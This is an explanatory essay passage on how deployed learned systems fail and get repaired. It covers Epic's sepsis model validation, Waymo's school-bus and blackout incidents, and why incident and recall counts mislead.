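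Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. Since sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the hospitalisations, these figures imply that the model caught only about a third of the cases.

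Much of the gap came from differences in what each side measured. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. An order is good evidence that a doctor already suspects an infection, so it improves the model's measured performance without telling the doctor anything new. A network that diagnoses collapsed lungs by detecting chest tubes relies on a similar shortcut.

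Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. On this view, the model did what its developers had trained it to do, and the fault was in the target they had chosen. No crash or error message could have revealed this. A nurse who saw a false alarm could not tell whether the model was wrong unusually often, and a missed case produced no alarm. To find the problem, researchers had to compare thousands of predictions with the patients' later outcomes.

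Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model in which AUCs ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals could retrain it on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

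| Results in four health systems | Original model | Second version |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were right, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time, the results matched or exceeded most of Epic's own figures, which were 0.83 to 0.86. But catching 60 per cent of cases required a threshold of 14 points out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases.

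The 60 per cent figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count available, because the second version is unreliable that early without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or about 42 per cent of the total.

A model in use can also change the data researchers use to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders, so some false alarms could count as correct predictions. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect less likely. They say there is no standard solution to this kind of drift, in which clinicians' reactions to a model change its measured performance.

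### Driverless cars and school buses

The sepsis model is a single formula or set of trees, but a driverless car runs many programs together, some learned and some hand-coded. In August 2025, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the change interacted with an existing feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

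Waymo did not specify in the recall report which parts of the software were learned. Developers commonly use neural networks to predict traffic, while a programmer could write a priority such as not blocking buses as an explicit rule. If Waymo built its software that way, the failure came from the interaction between a learned part and a hand-coded one. The older feature had not caused this problem until the predictions changed.

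On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November they had updated all the affected cars. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but there had been no collisions. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October after media reports, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

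The violations continued, and the Austin school district reported another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had been adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

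Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if they had become less frequent, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update and the investigation continued long after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is not public, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

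At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport-accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. Its software sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus illegally. In an incident count, this would appear as another failure of the driverless system, although a person gave the wrong answer.

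### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's remote workers were also central to a larger failure on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

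Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

This pattern is typical of an overloaded queue. Suppose remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, most cars get a quick reply. At 110, the backlog grows by ten every minute, so after an hour a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits six minutes. Requesting help is a form of abstention that works well when only a few cars do it at a time, but the blackout caused many cars to do it at once.

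Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of these stops. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later hearing, gives a consistent figure of at least 63 manual retrievals. It also describes more than 1,500 robotaxis as stalled, apparently counting stops as cars, and reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

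The cars usually recognised dark signals, probably using a learned model. People had chosen the policy of asking for confirmation and decided how many workers would be available to answer. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Consistent with that diagnosis, Waymo's repairs added an alarm for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that the cars send fewer requests.

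### Repairing a program and repairing a model

The table compares the cases by how soon people noticed the failure and how they repaired it.

| Case | Trigger | Loss | Time to notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Number too large for its format | Rocket and cargo | Seconds | Board published the cause after 45 days |
| CrowdStrike | Update used an input that was not supplied | 8.5 million computers crashed | About an hour | Missing check added in 6 days; 99% of machines online after 10 |
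| Horizon | Accounting bugs | About 1,000 wrongful prosecutions | About two decades before a court accepted the cause | Compensation still incomplete in 2025 |
| Epic's original sepsis model | Poorly chosen training target | Missed cases and many false alarms | About three years | New version in 2022; some hospitals kept the old one |
| Waymo and school buses | New predictions set off an older feature | 12 citations before the update | Days to weeks | Updated in about eight weeks; violations continued |
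| Waymo in the blackout | Too many requests for help at once | Blocked streets and a delayed ambulance | Under an hour after requests surged | Service resumed next day; alarm added within six weeks |

Failures that produced obvious errors were noticed fastest, but they still did a lot of damage. Ariane 5's software raised an exception too late to save the rocket, whereas an early warning about a faulty sepsis model could have prevented harm to later patients.

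Once engineers found the unprotected conversion and the missing length check, they could state exactly what was wrong and how to fix it. Epic had no comparable line of code to correct, and adding a few points to every risk score would have changed how many alerts the model raised but not which patients it ranked highest. To improve the ranking, Epic had to reconsider what the model should predict, drop or change misleading inputs, and fit a new model to data.

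Distributing that repair also took longer. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the original. CrowdStrike could send one correction to all its customers, but to use a retrained sepsis model well, a hospital has to test it on its own patients and choose a new threshold.

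When a learned system is hard to correct, engineers can restrict where it operates. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down, but still drove in. The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy while the company developed a final one. Such a restriction is quick to apply and easy to inspect, but it doesn't make the car better at handling a flood that nobody predicted.

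Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on its software, after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's June letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In November, California barred the cars from its freeways. The state cited three cars that had driven into construction zones and another that had tried to pass a police car slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo announced two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still developing a remedy, and the other concerned intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

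A fault in a learned system can also return after it has been repaired, because retraining changes many weights at once and may undo behaviour that an earlier version had learned. Engineers therefore keep the cases that once caused trouble and test every new version on them, as programmers do with old bugs. A programmer who has corrected the code and seen the test pass has good reason to think the bug is gone, but a learned model that passes the old cases may still fail on slightly different ones.

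### Why incident counts mislead

Counting failures across many systems can mislead, just as relying on a handful of famous cases can, because an incident database contains only failures that someone noticed, attributed to the system and reported. Suppose two programs each fail 1,000 times, one by crashing and the other by giving plausible wrong answers. If people report 95 per cent of the crashes and 5 per cent of the wrong answers, the database will contain 950 failures of the first program and 50 of the second, making the second look 19 times as reliable.

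Companies also control much of the evidence. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo would not disclose how many cars had stalled in the blackout (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It released the number of stops three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had per remote worker.

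Even a complete count of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how much the system was used. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation. At that rate, the 12 citations, which fell within about seven weeks, amount to one for every 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no stopped school bus, so the relevant figure is the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally. Calculating it requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

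Recall totals also don't measure how often a fault occurred or how much harm it did. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, 3,791 in May 2026 and 3,871 in June, and the November recalls covered all 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The increase mostly reflects a growing fleet, because a software fault usually affects every car that runs the same version.

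Comparing recalls of medical devices with and without AI would raise the same difficulties. A device that stops working is likely to prompt a report, while a vendor may simply replace a poor prediction model with a new version, as Epic did. Devices with AI may also be newer, do different jobs and receive closer scrutiny. A fair comparison would have to match the two groups on these points and count how often clinicians used each device.

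A system can also be safe on average and still have particular weaknesses. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that figure is accurate, the cars are much safer than people in that respect, but they can still mishandle a school bus that most drivers would recognise at once. The crash rate matters most to someone deciding whether to allow the cars on the road at all, while a school district also needs to know what they do when a bus stops. KataGo was likewise highly skilled on average but had a similar weakness.
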